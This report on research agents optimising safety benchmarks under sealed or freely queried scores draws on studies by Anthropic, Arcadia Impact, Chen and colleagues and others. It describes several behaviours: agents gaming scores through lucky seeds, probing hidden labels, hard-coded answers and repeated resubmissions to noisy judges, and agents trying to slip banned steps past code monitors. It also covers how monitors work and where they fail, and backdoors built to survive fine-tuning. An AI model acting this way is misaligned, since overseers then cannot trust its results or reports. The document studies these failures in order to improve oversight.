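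Storing results in files solves much of this problem. When He and colleagues had a separate agent run the experiments, store the results, and return only their locations, the main agent's session had to be compressed only half as often. Ding and colleagues went further and kept a memory of findings, each linked to the experiment it came from. An agent that joins late can look up what happened in an early experiment, and failed ideas are as easy to find as successful ones.

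The longer agents build on results from the same test, the more chances they have to fit it. In Ding and colleagues' maths experiment with three planning agents, the average score on the 2024 competition rose from 47.78% to 54.44% late in the search. On the 2025 competition, which the agents had not used, the average peaked at 46.67% and ended at 41.11%. Ding and colleagues say this is consistent with overfitting to the reused test.

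These percentages are based on few problems. Each average covers three runs of 30 problems, so the models gained six problems out of 90 on the reused test and lost five out of 90 on the other. The drop is also measured from the highest point on a noisy curve, which was probably a little high by chance. The later part of the search may have been wasted, but the final 41.11% was still well above the 33.33% that the model reached with randomly chosen training data.

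It isn't clear how much memory contributed. Ding and colleagues also developed five candidates independently, without access to earlier results. The best model solved 15 of the 30 problems and averaged 62.83% on the held-out benchmarks, above the 60.12% for agents that saw all earlier scores. Memory might matter more over 150 experiments than over five.

### Clues in file names and published papers

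Some leaks don't involve a query. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, give the file name "scheming_test.py" as an example of a mistake that a human researcher is unlikely to make and reviewers may therefore miss. They add that models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could also leak through features of the writing that a reviewer wouldn't think to check.

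A model that sees such a clue may behave better than usual because it recognises a test. Agents produce a lot of text that could contain these clues. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study proposed 1,601 methods, each with its own code and a short paper, and nobody could have read all of that closely.

A short description of a benchmark can help an agent as much as many queries. Chen and colleagues deliberately told their agents what each of the optimised benchmarks measured, how the untrained model had scored and what might improve the result. For a benchmark on made-up claims, the advice was to answer using only what the source passage said. Human researchers usually know this much about the benchmarks they work on. But if a lab wants to hide what a sealed diagnostic measures, one sentence like this could defeat the purpose of keeping the items and scores secret.

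Published papers can contain the same information. Chen and colleagues' write-up names the benchmark they held back for each of the ten faults. This didn't harm their own experiment, because the agents had already finished. But if another lab repeated the experiment with the same benchmarks, its agents could find the list by searching the web, which is a normal part of their work. A later model might not need to search, because the write-up could be in its training data.

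This last route is plausible but much less well supported than the others. A model may read a paper in training and never recall it at the right moment, and a general description doesn't reveal individual items. But Ding and colleagues warn that results once held in reserve can become feedback for later generations, through memory or through the training of new research agents. A lab that publishes detailed accounts of its sealed tests should probably assume that future agents will know roughly what those tests measure. Drawing fresh items would not solve this, because they would measure the same things.

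### Agents that make the same mistakes

Five copies of one model are less varied than five people. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents with the same weights, training data and training process will tend to make the same errors. They imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a model is safe. Together the papers would be strong evidence if they were independent, but they would give little more evidence than one paper if all ten rested on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave.

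The same problem arises when a lab asks agents to check whether a recipe works only on the test. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of missing this flaw. All five will miss it in about one case in 3,000 if their errors are independent, but in one case in five if they always make the same errors.

Chen and colleagues found that their agents' ideas became very similar. In an experiment on jailbreaks, they gave five agents five different ideas from human researchers and sorted the resulting methods into eight families. At first, the agents explored more widely than a team that started from one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, the methods were about as varied as if 92% came from one family and 8% from another.

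Identical weights are only one possible reason the agents converged. They also shared a forum and a literature review, and had an incentive to copy whatever scored best. People converge too. In the same study, the best human idea for reducing deception and the best agent method had the same basic approach of training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure.

Similar ideas also help the lab in one way, because luck inflates their top score less than it would for unrelated ideas. But if all the agents share a misunderstanding of what honesty requires, their methods will have the same fault, and the test will expose it only if its designers thought to check for it.

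### Resetting an agent

However, a lab can control what an agent knows in a way that it can't with people. Bertran and colleagues point out that a fresh agent keeps nothing from an earlier run except what is included in its prompt. A person who has seen a test result can't forget it on request. A lab could hire somebody new for each stage of a project, but this would be slow and expensive, and the new person might still talk to the old one.

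Bertran and colleagues used this property to control exactly what passed from one agent to another. The first agent searched for a good model and could access the validation data only through an evaluation program that returned a score or a single bit. A second agent then tried to reproduce the result in a separate workspace. It had the training data and a short written message, but not the first agent's code or notes. It could not query the validation data, so information about that data could reach it only through the message.

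A lab can also record everything an agent receives. Ding and colleagues' system gave every agent a fixed list of inputs for each task, so an investigator could later check which results informed a decision. For example, the agent that analysed an experiment did not receive the hypothesis the experiment was meant to test. An investigator studying a human team can read its emails and meeting notes, but can't recover what people said over lunch or remembered from an earlier project.

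These controls work only if the lab enforces them. Ding and colleagues say they instructed their agents to use only the supplied inputs, which fails if the agents disobey. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation files out of the workspace. Even then, a reset clears only what an agent has learned since its training. Anything its model learned about a test from published papers remains, and an agent with web access can look up whatever else has been published.

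Resetting an agent also doesn't erase what the people running the project remember. A manager who has seen the sealed results and writes the fresh agent's prompt can reveal those results through the wording. The lab can limit this by having the manager choose from eight prompts written before the test. The choice then reveals at most three bits of information, and the lab has a record of which prompt the agent received.

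## What did agents do when they could query a hidden score freely?

Two groups of researchers reported in 2026 what AI agents did when they could query a hidden score as often as they liked. Both groups told the agents to raise the score, so it wasn't a sealed diagnostic, and an agent that queried it hundreds of times broke no rule. The results are evidence of how agents treat a score they are allowed to query, not of whether they would break into a test that a lab had told them to leave alone.

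### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. This problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, stands in for the difficulty people will have supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

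The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student a Qwen model with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The teacher labelled the training examples, and some of its labels were wrong. The agents had to find a way of training the student that made it accurate anyway. Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

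PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time has a PGR of 0.75.

The researchers removed all correct labels from the agents' isolated workspaces. An agent trained a model, sent the model's predictions for the test examples to a remote server and got back a PGR, with no limit on submissions. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download each other's code. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data.

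Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. The agents worked much longer in total, since 800 hours is 100 eight-hour working days and the researchers spent at most 14 between them.

Free access to the scores didn't guarantee a result like this. In a second run, nine agents started without separate suggestions and soon settled on a few similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, that team's PGR was almost three times the human baseline, which puts it below 0.7. Both teams could query the server without limit, so something else must explain most of the difference.

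### How the agents exploited the score

Wen and colleagues tried to make their tasks hard to cheat on. In a coding task, for instance, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess the label from the difficulty alone. The agents still raised the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, and they found new ways after the researchers patched the environment.

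One tactic was to train the same method with many random seeds (numbers that fix chance details such as the order of the examples) and keep the model that scored best. Each seed produces a slightly different model, so this selected for luck. In an extreme case, an agent used its luckiest model to train the next generation of models, then selected again. Wen and colleagues concede that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set.

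Agents also inferred some of the hidden labels. They picked the five test examples they were least sure about, changed those predictions, and worked out the answers from how the score responded. This resembles the majority-vote attack on leaderboards but is more targeted. It was easy here because the server accepted predictions. Chen and colleagues had their agents submit trained weights instead, which makes it much harder to change one answer at a time.

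Other exploits relied on patterns in the data. In a maths task, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. In the coding task, agents grouped the programs by which language model had probably written them and learned which groups contained more correct ones. Some agents wrote tests and ran the programs. Running the programs gives accurate labels, but it doesn't help with the real problem of supervising work that nobody can check so easily.

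These exploits differ in how much they depend on the scores, and in how a lab could detect them.

| Exploit | Scores needed | Would fresh examples from the same source expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing lucky seeds | Many | Yes |
| Inferring individual labels | A few | Yes |
| Using patterns in the data | Few or none | No |
| Running the programs | None | No |

Testing a method on examples from a different source may not reveal that it exploits a pattern in the data. Each of Wen and colleagues' tasks had a second test set from a different source, such as competition problems for maths. In maths and coding, methods that exploited data patterns did well on that set too. The researchers therefore recommend trying every method on an entirely new dataset. Anthropic adds that people should inspect the agents' methods as well as their results, and says it detected and disqualified entries that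 used hacks such as the maths shortcut.

The main search used only the chat task, because it was the hardest of the three to exploit. Shortcuts in the maths and coding data therefore can't explain the score of 0.97. Lucky seeds and inferred labels could explain part of it, but Wen and colleagues don't report how much.

A rough calculation suggests that lucky selection and inferred labels account for only a small part of the gain in PGR. Suppose the test had 1,000 examples, the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling was 80%. The measured accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. The best of 150 equally good models with independent errors would score about 3.6 points above its true accuracy, which is 0.18 of PGR given the 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling. Five inferred labels would add at most half a point of accuracy, or 0.025 of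 PGR. Models trained with different seeds tend to make the same mistakes, which would reduce the effect of luck, while repeated rounds of selection would increase it. Even so, these effects would be unlikely to raise PGR from 0.23 to 0.97.

PGR also magnifies small errors. A one-point error in accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, and by 0.2 when the gap is 5. A lab therefore needs a larger test if it reports progress on a scale like this instead of as plain accuracy.

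### Limits on submissions

Wen and colleagues say that capping the number of scored submissions suppressed the exploits only when the cap was very strict, at around 10 submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same exploits appeared.

Ten submissions is very few compared with the about 150 methods that Chen and colleagues' five agents had scored in at most 240 agent-hours. With a cap of 10, the agents would have received one score for every 24 agent-hours and would have had to choose most of their experiments by some other measure.

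It makes sense that a looser cap would fail, because an agent can infer a few labels from a few submissions. It can also compare seeds on its own data first and submit only the promising ones. The counting argument is consistent with this. With 10 exact scores on a 10,000-item test, the upper bound on the error is about 7 points, which is lower than the 30 points for 200 scores but still five times the 1.4 points for a single model fixed in advance.

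However, this is weak evidence for a general rule about caps. Wen and colleagues give no figures for caps of 20, 50 or 100, and don't say which exploits each cap prevented. It's hard to see how any cap could stop an agent from running programs to find the correct labels, because that requires no scores. They also describe whether the exploits appeared, not how much harm they did. A cap of 100 might leave every exploit in place and still reduce score inflation substantially. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the search under several caps and score the winners on fresh examples each time.

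### Did the gains carry over?

The researchers applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to the maths and coding tasks. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not add or remove any part of a method. Anthropic reports that the better method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse. Wen and colleagues explain that this method depended heavily on the student's own judgments before training, which were much weaker for code.

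This is good evidence that the best method works for these two small models. A lucky seed or a stolen label from the chat test would not help on a maths test. If these had produced most of the 0.97, the method's scores should have fallen back towards the baseline on both new tasks. The new scores may be slightly too high if the researchers used the same tests to adjust the settings, but that seems unlikely to account for a PGR of 0.94.

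Wen and colleagues had less success when they adapted one method to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and trained the model to predict which replies people would find helpful. The best version improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The two accounts differ on which method this was. In its summary, Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method. But Wen and colleagues, whose account is more detailed, identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best. If they are right, we learn little from the trial about the method that scored 0.97.

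The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly by checking how strongly the student already prefers one reply to the other. It then trains the student on the corrected labels. On the production data, the student's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B. They think letting it reason first might have worked better.

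The method could have failed in the same way even if the agents had never seen a test score, because it relies on a signal that was strong in one setting and weak in another. But the scores may have contributed indirectly. The agents spent 800 hours learning what worked on one chat dataset with one pair of models, so they had reason to keep ideas that suited those conditions. A human team that tuned its methods on a single dataset would run the same risk.

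A simpler experiment could show which explanation is right. The researchers could collect new chat examples from the same sources and run the 0.78 method on them with the original two models. If its PGR fell sharply, the agents had overfitted to the test examples. If it stayed near 0.78, the cause would be the move to a different model and dataset.

### Arcadia Impact's case studies

In 2026, Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, published three case studies of its own automated research. In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of how the system would score them. They submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, and could read each other's work. The system scored every submission against a hidden measure and posted the score to a leaderboard. A run typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

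That was more than the researchers could read closely, and the agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as a run went on. The researchers therefore used "check-ins", in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. A second model rated the agent from 0, for pursuing only the measurement, to 100, for pursuing what the researchers really wanted.

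Arcadia Impact acknowledges that an agent's account of itself is weak evidence. The wording of the question about competition also suggests the answer the researchers suspect. But they used low ratings to decide where to look in the logs, and could then confirm the problem by checking the submissions.

In the simplest case, the agents had to teach a model made-up bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the rest when it saw only some of them. The score was the model's accuracy on hidden data, as long as the model stayed coherent. The best score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work.

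The check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the public score, which the system provided for practice, was "uninformative", and had started optimising the hidden score directly. Nothing in the set-up discouraged this, since the hidden score determined the agents' ranking and they could query it without penalty. The public score therefore protected the hidden one only as long as the agents chose to use it.

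A third agent decided that the differences between its best submissions were mostly noise, then made more than ten submissions in a row with almost identical settings. This is re-running for luck, which means resubmitting essentially the same method in the hope that random variation will raise the score. The agent explained in a check-in that "the finalist takes my maximum", and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

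The agent had understood its incentives correctly, because a leaderboard that keeps each agent's best score rewards lucky scores as if they were real improvements. Arcadia Impact judged that these episodes hadn't spoiled the run as a whole, but the researcher had missed them.

### Gambling on a noisy judge

In a more open-ended task, the agents came to rely entirely on re-running for luck. Arcadia Impact asked them to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were adopting Claude's opinions by talking to it. Language models judged the drafts. Arcadia Impact hoped that each submission would add evidence or improve the argument, but after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed.

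The agents noticed almost immediately that the judges' scores were inconsistent. The same text had scored 5.75 once and 3.0 another time, and one agent called the debate part of the scoring "a lottery". From then on, they all resubmitted the same text repeatedly, hoping for a new high score.

Yang and Chen observed that identical submissions can't raise the top score on a fixed test with a fixed grader, because they all get the same score. They can raise it if the judge gives different scores to the same text. If the scores for one draft have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 16 submissions of that draft will score about 1.8 points above its average. An agent can gain this much without learning anything about the task. Many safety tests also use language models as graders, so a lab that returned their scores to an agent could have the same problem.

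The researchers tried three times to change the agents' behaviour:

- They left comments telling the agents to try new things. The agents made slightly larger changes to the wording, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting.
- They changed the weights in the scoring. The agents worked out that half of the score now came from a model that debated the post, and ran practice debates on models of their own. They concluded that the scores were still noisy and went back to resubmitting.
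- They gave the agents a version of the post that a researcher had been writing independently. The agents submitted it, saw that it didn't score well and went back to resubmitting.

Arcadia Impact points out that these requests conflicted with the original instruction to maximise the score, and that the agents seemed determined to follow the original one. The interventions also left the incentive to resubmit in place, because the judge was still noisy, agents could still resubmit freely, and the leaderboard still kept the best result. If the system had averaged several judgments of each distinct draft, a lucky result would have helped much less.

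The task may have encouraged some of this. The agents had to argue for a conclusion the researchers had chosen in advance, and Arcadia Impact suggests the agents may have inferred that misrepresenting results was acceptable. A neutral question might have led to better behaviour, but the organisation hasn't yet tested this.

### What happened when the researchers repeated the runs

Arcadia Impact reran the blog task with Claude Opus 4.8 in place of Claude Fable 5. The new run lasted 16 hours instead of 6, had a different number of agents and included no interventions. The agents settled on the same strategy. One described resubmitting an exact copy of an earlier draft as "a near-zero-downside probe".

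The two runs also shared their best evidence. In both, the agents examined Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models, and found that one of its test suites had a Claude model written into the code. They then calculated what share of the changes to Inspect had come from Claude. Nobody had suggested this to them. Two runs of one task are too few to show how often agents will do this, but the second run makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke.

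The second run included some better work, which the researcher had missed after dismissing the whole run. One agent restarted partway through without its earlier conversation. It stopped resubmitting drafts and began collecting and analysing posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. But the leaderboard still gave it the same incentive, and when it lost first place, it immediately returned to chasing the score.

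### When the score stopped being useful

The score failed in Arcadia Impact's most successful run. The task was to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, that would survive random fine-tuning, while preserving the model's general abilities. The system fine-tuned each submitted model in a fixed way and then checked whether the backdoor was still there.

The agents immediately reached the top of this scale, so they designed harder tests and worked against those instead. By the end, they had found a way to install backdoors that random fine-tuning didn't remove. When the researchers repeated the run with one agent fewer, the new group also concluded that the score was useless and built stronger tests.

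Arcadia Impact interprets this as the agents being able to pursue the spirit of the task because they could no longer pursue the letter of it. A test that gives nearly every candidate the maximum score also leaks very little information, since the agents keep getting the same score. But such a test is useless as a final check, because it can't distinguish a good method from a poor one. The agents also kept optimising for scores, using their own in place of the hidden one, and could have overfitted to those as well.

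The task may matter more than the missing score. Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning is a fairly clear question, and an agent can make the test harder just by fine-tuning more aggressively. It's much less obvious how to build a harder test of whether a blog post is persuasive and true.

A larger study suggests that removing the score is not enough to prevent shortcuts. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs of eight agent systems on 100 research tasks, 70 of which were open-ended and gave the agents no score to raise. Across all 100 tasks, agents replaced the required measure with one they could satisfy more easily in 68% of runs, and relied on circular checks or similar shortcuts in 69%. An AI judge made these assessments, and it agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs.

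On the 30 tasks that did have a score, the shortcuts were what Fei and colleagues call grader-fitting, in which an agent improves its score without doing the work the score should measure. In one case, an agent was supposed to search for the version of a quantum error-correcting code with the lowest error rate. It submitted a program that contained a working search but skipped it by default and returned a stored answer. In another, the agent was supposed to learn from data how to solve a family of equations. It found the exact solution to one of them in the task's documentation and submitted that without reading the training data.

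### Would other agents do the same?

Both Anthropic and Arcadia Impact used Claude models, and agents from different companies can respond differently to the same score. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex three runs each to build a program that identifies Quran verses from error-filled transcripts of recitations. The agents could see the correct answers for the examples on which they were scored. Codex reduced its error score to about a tenth of Claude's, largely by writing 19 to 41 verse identifiers directly into its program in each run. Claude hard-coded none and stopped early with shorter, more general programs.

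Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a held-out test set, told both agents about it, removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from each other. The memorisation disappeared. Codex's programs also did slightly better than Claude's at identifying and separating verses in the held-out recordings, so its earlier cheating didn't mean it lacked a good method. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, we can't tell which mattered. Hiding the answers may have been enough, since an agent can't easily copy answers it never sees.

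Newer models may also cheat less. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of their runs with Claude Opus 4.8. In some of those runs, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security start-up Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and above 10% for models from several other companies.

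If those rates carried over to a project with 150 experiments, a lab could expect about one case of cheating with GPT-6.2 Astra and about six with either Claude model. But an agent that rarely cheats may still use a hidden score often. If it's allowed to submit as often as it likes, it can try another seed, or send the same draft to a noisy judge again, without breaking any rule.

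## How well did isolation and monitoring protect a held-out safety benchmark?

The agents in those experiments could query the score that decided whether they had succeeded. In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues also let agents query some safety benchmarks freely, but for each of ten faults they hid one more benchmark and never told the agents their results on it. We can therefore compare the agents' progress on benchmarks they reused with their progress on those they had never queried.

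### What the agents knew

Each agent started with a written briefing and learned more as the run went on.

| Information | Benchmarks being optimised | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Yes | Yes, according to an appendix |
| Its name | Yes | No |
| The untrained model's score | Yes | No |
| A hint about how to improve | Yes | No |
| A result after each submission | Yes | No |
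| Other agents' results | Yes, on the leaderboard and forum | No |
| The agent's own earlier results | Yes, in its memory file | No |
| Test items | No | No |

In the main text, Chen and colleagues say that the briefing never mentions the held-out benchmark. But in an appendix, they list a note in the briefing telling the agent that its methods will be re-tested on a separate benchmark it will never see. Both statements could be true if the first means only that the briefing doesn't name or describe the benchmark.

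The note warned the agents about a hidden test, which gave them a reason to prefer methods that should work broadly. That is good for the lab, but agents without such a warning might overfit more than these did.

### How the researchers hid the benchmark

The researchers stored the held-out data under a separate user account. Only the evaluator could read it, and the operating system refused access to the account that ran the agents. This is safer than telling agents not to look, because it works even if they disobey.

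Isolation protects only the researchers' own copy of the benchmark. Most of the held-out benchmarks came from published datasets, and the agents could search the web. To stop them from training on such data, the researchers had a monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code for every method before training. It rejected any method that used benchmark data, including data from the held-out benchmark, or training data that came from the agent itself or a larger model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the agent's written description. The evaluator scored only approved code, and the agent had to seek approval again after any edit.

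An agent could have used a held-out benchmark by accident. The best human idea for reducing deception, which Chen and colleagues reproduce, takes its training questions from SciQ, a public set of science questions. SciQ was also the held-out benchmark for another fault, concealing uncertainty. An agent working on that fault could have chosen SciQ in good faith, and only the code monitor would have stopped it. The agent might then have inferred from the rejection which benchmark was hidden. Chen and colleagues don't say whether anything like this happened.

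### Did the gains carry over?

The agents raised their scores on all ten faults. The table shows how much of the gap to a perfect score they closed on the optimised benchmarks, and how the held-out benchmark differed.

| Fault | Gap closed on optimised benchmarks | What the held-out benchmark tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
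| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen type of jailbreak |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different privacy law |
| Power seeking | 41% | Different text-adventure games |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
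| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback from a user |

For each of the ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This is good evidence that the agents had found real improvements. If the methods had no effect on average and the results were independent, all ten would beat the untrained model only about once in 1,000 tries.

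Because isolation kept all held-out results from the agents, the counting argument limits the error on a 200-item held-out benchmark to about 10 points, the same as for a single model fixed in advance. On the optimised benchmarks, 150 detailed results raise the limit above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Chen and colleagues accept that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards.

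The researchers then applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the held-out gains remained.

Petri, the final test, was harder because it shared no scenarios or format with the benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented situations meant to bring out the fault and talked to the model for one, three or five turns. A second copy of Sonnet rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and length of conversation. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, Petri's results are limited by the abilities of the auditor and judge models, and some scenarios may be recognisable as tests.

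For two faults, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard, using three-turn conversations.

| Method | Petri score for deception | Petri score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Selected method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The prompt injection method closed 86% of the gap to the safest Petri score, slightly more than on the optimised benchmarks. The deception method closed only 28%, compared with 82% on the optimised benchmarks. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Petri judges a conversation by its worst moment. Still, the agents may have overfitted to MASK, because all of the optimised deception benchmarks were parts of it.

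In both cases, methods near the middle of the leaderboard did about as well under Petri as the selected ones. Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the small models may have been close to their limit after half an hour of training, or safety may have kept improving too slowly to detect with four methods per fault. Luck could also have inflated the top scores.

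The sycophancy results from another experiment show more clearly that a higher score on the reused tests didn't reliably mean a safer model. The researchers repeated the search but allowed only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. For sycophancy, the agents closed 34% of the gap on the optimised benchmarks, up from 23%, but under Petri their best method did worse than the one from the ordinary search and only slightly better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the same restriction left the optimised score at 41% but made the model much safer under Petri.

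### What happened with only one benchmark

The researchers attribute the good results on held-out benchmarks partly to using several benchmarks at once. To test this, they had one team optimise a single prompt injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks that the other agents had been optimising, it made the model worse on one (−11.9%) and closed 2.0% of the gap on the other.

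Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to the one benchmark. Yet their chart shows that it also closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the benchmark they had held out for this fault. They do not discuss this result. If they had checked only InjecAgent, they would have concluded that the method worked well elsewhere. A single held-out benchmark can therefore miss a serious failure to generalise, even if no agent has learned anything about that benchmark.

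When the experiment was repeated on jailbreaks, three eight-agent teams each optimised a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on three measures it had not optimised was within 0.03 of zero.

This average is hard to interpret because one of its three measures, as Chen and colleagues explain in the web version, is the share of harmless requests the model answers. A method that made the model refuse more requests of all kinds could raise both safety scores and lower this one, leaving the average unchanged. But they say that two of the three measures fell for each team, so at least one safety score must have fallen.

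These results contradict the researchers' statement that an agent can't overfit a benchmark without seeing the test items, but they don't show whether the agents fitted the benchmark's particular items or its general style.

### The pass-or-fail check on general abilities

The pass-or-fail check used three tests, which covered knowledge, maths and following instructions. A model failed only if it scored below the untrained model by more than the allowance for sampling error. With 200 to 300 items per test, a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 points before it failed.

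On the instruction-following test, IFEval, all ten selected methods scored lower than the untrained model, and five lost 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to be sampling error, but if error were the only cause, some of the ten scores should have risen. The agents had probably found methods that sacrificed some of this ability without failing the check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. They also tested no abilities outside these three areas.

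### What the monitors caught

After each run, the researchers used another monitor to look for cheating in the agents' logs, including their written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 rated how suspicious sections of each log were on a scale from 1 to 5, and a method was flagged if any section scored 4 or more. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged log in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. The categories below add up to 44 because some methods fall into more than one.

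| Type of cheating | Methods |
|---|---|
| Re-running an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score | 26 |
| Writing training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 |
| Trying to mislead the reviewer about a banned step | 8 |

Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. The researchers selected none of the 39. One agent reasoned that re-running was rational because it was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

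In one case of format copying, an agent wrote training data that resembled IFEval and planned to describe it to the monitor as generic. This differs only slightly from acceptable work. The method the researchers selected for deception also trained the model to follow format instructions that a program can check, and its write-up cites IFEval as a source for the idea. The monitor approved the method, and the write-up states that it copies no benchmark's items or phrasing. Such training could preserve a useful skill, raise the score on one test, or both.

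The true rate of cheating may be above 2.4%, because the monitor may miss some cheats. Chen and colleagues don't report how many it misses, which they could measure by planting known cheats in some logs. The agents and the main monitors also ran on the same model, so they may share blind spots.

Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. The researchers add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. However, in at least 13 of the 39 methods, all involving something other than a re-run, agents tried to get copied formats or banned plans past a monitor.

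The rate also depends heavily on the task. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the Center for AI Safety measured an 11% cheating rate for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan measured 4.1% for the same model, according to TechRadar. A lab therefore shouldn't expect a 2.4% rate in a different project.

Even a perfect monitor for cheating would miss overfitting through permitted queries. The held-out benchmark could reveal it, because a method that suits only the optimised benchmarks should score worse on it.

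### How sealed was the held-out benchmark?

The agents received no held-out results during the main runs, but the researchers used those results to choose one of the top three methods for further study.

Using the held-out benchmark to choose among three methods leaked very little information, at most 1.6 bits. If the three methods were equally good and their errors independent, the highest scorer's result would be about 3 points too high on a 200-item test. The main held-out results avoid this bias because they are for whichever method led the leaderboard. But the larger models were tested on the same held-out benchmark that the researchers had used to select the method, so those results may be slightly too high.

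A more serious weakness is that some held-out benchmarks closely resembled the optimised ones. For power seeking, the agents optimised scores on games from a text-adventure collection called MACHIAVELLI, and the held-out benchmark used other games from it. For privacy, the researchers held out a benchmark's questions about GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, while the agents optimised scores on the rest. Gains on these two held-out benchmarks show that a method works on new scenarios, but they may still depend on the benchmark's format or grading. The other eight held-out benchmarks came from different sources, so they provide better evidence.

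The researchers also chose each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the optimised ones. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure, and they treated lying on instruction as a different problem. This is a fair way to test whether a method works in new situations, but a model could pass both sets of tests and still lie whenever a user asked it to. Petri doesn't fill this gap, because the researchers told its auditor to target the same mechanism.

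### When Petri became the target

In the two week-long runs, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents optimised Petri scores directly. They tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, including deception, sycophancy and encouragement of self-harm. Chen and colleagues chose Petri because public benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 evaluations of every submitted model, whereas one audit of 548 conversations could cover all ten behaviours.

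The agents tried to maximise this score:

score = (k / 10) × G

Here k is the number of behaviours that improved, and G is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on those behaviours. A method that closed half the gap on one behaviour and improved nothing else would score only 5%, so agents had to improve many behaviours to do well.

The best accepted method scored 21.6% on the smaller model and 38.7% on the larger one. The average Petri rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one.

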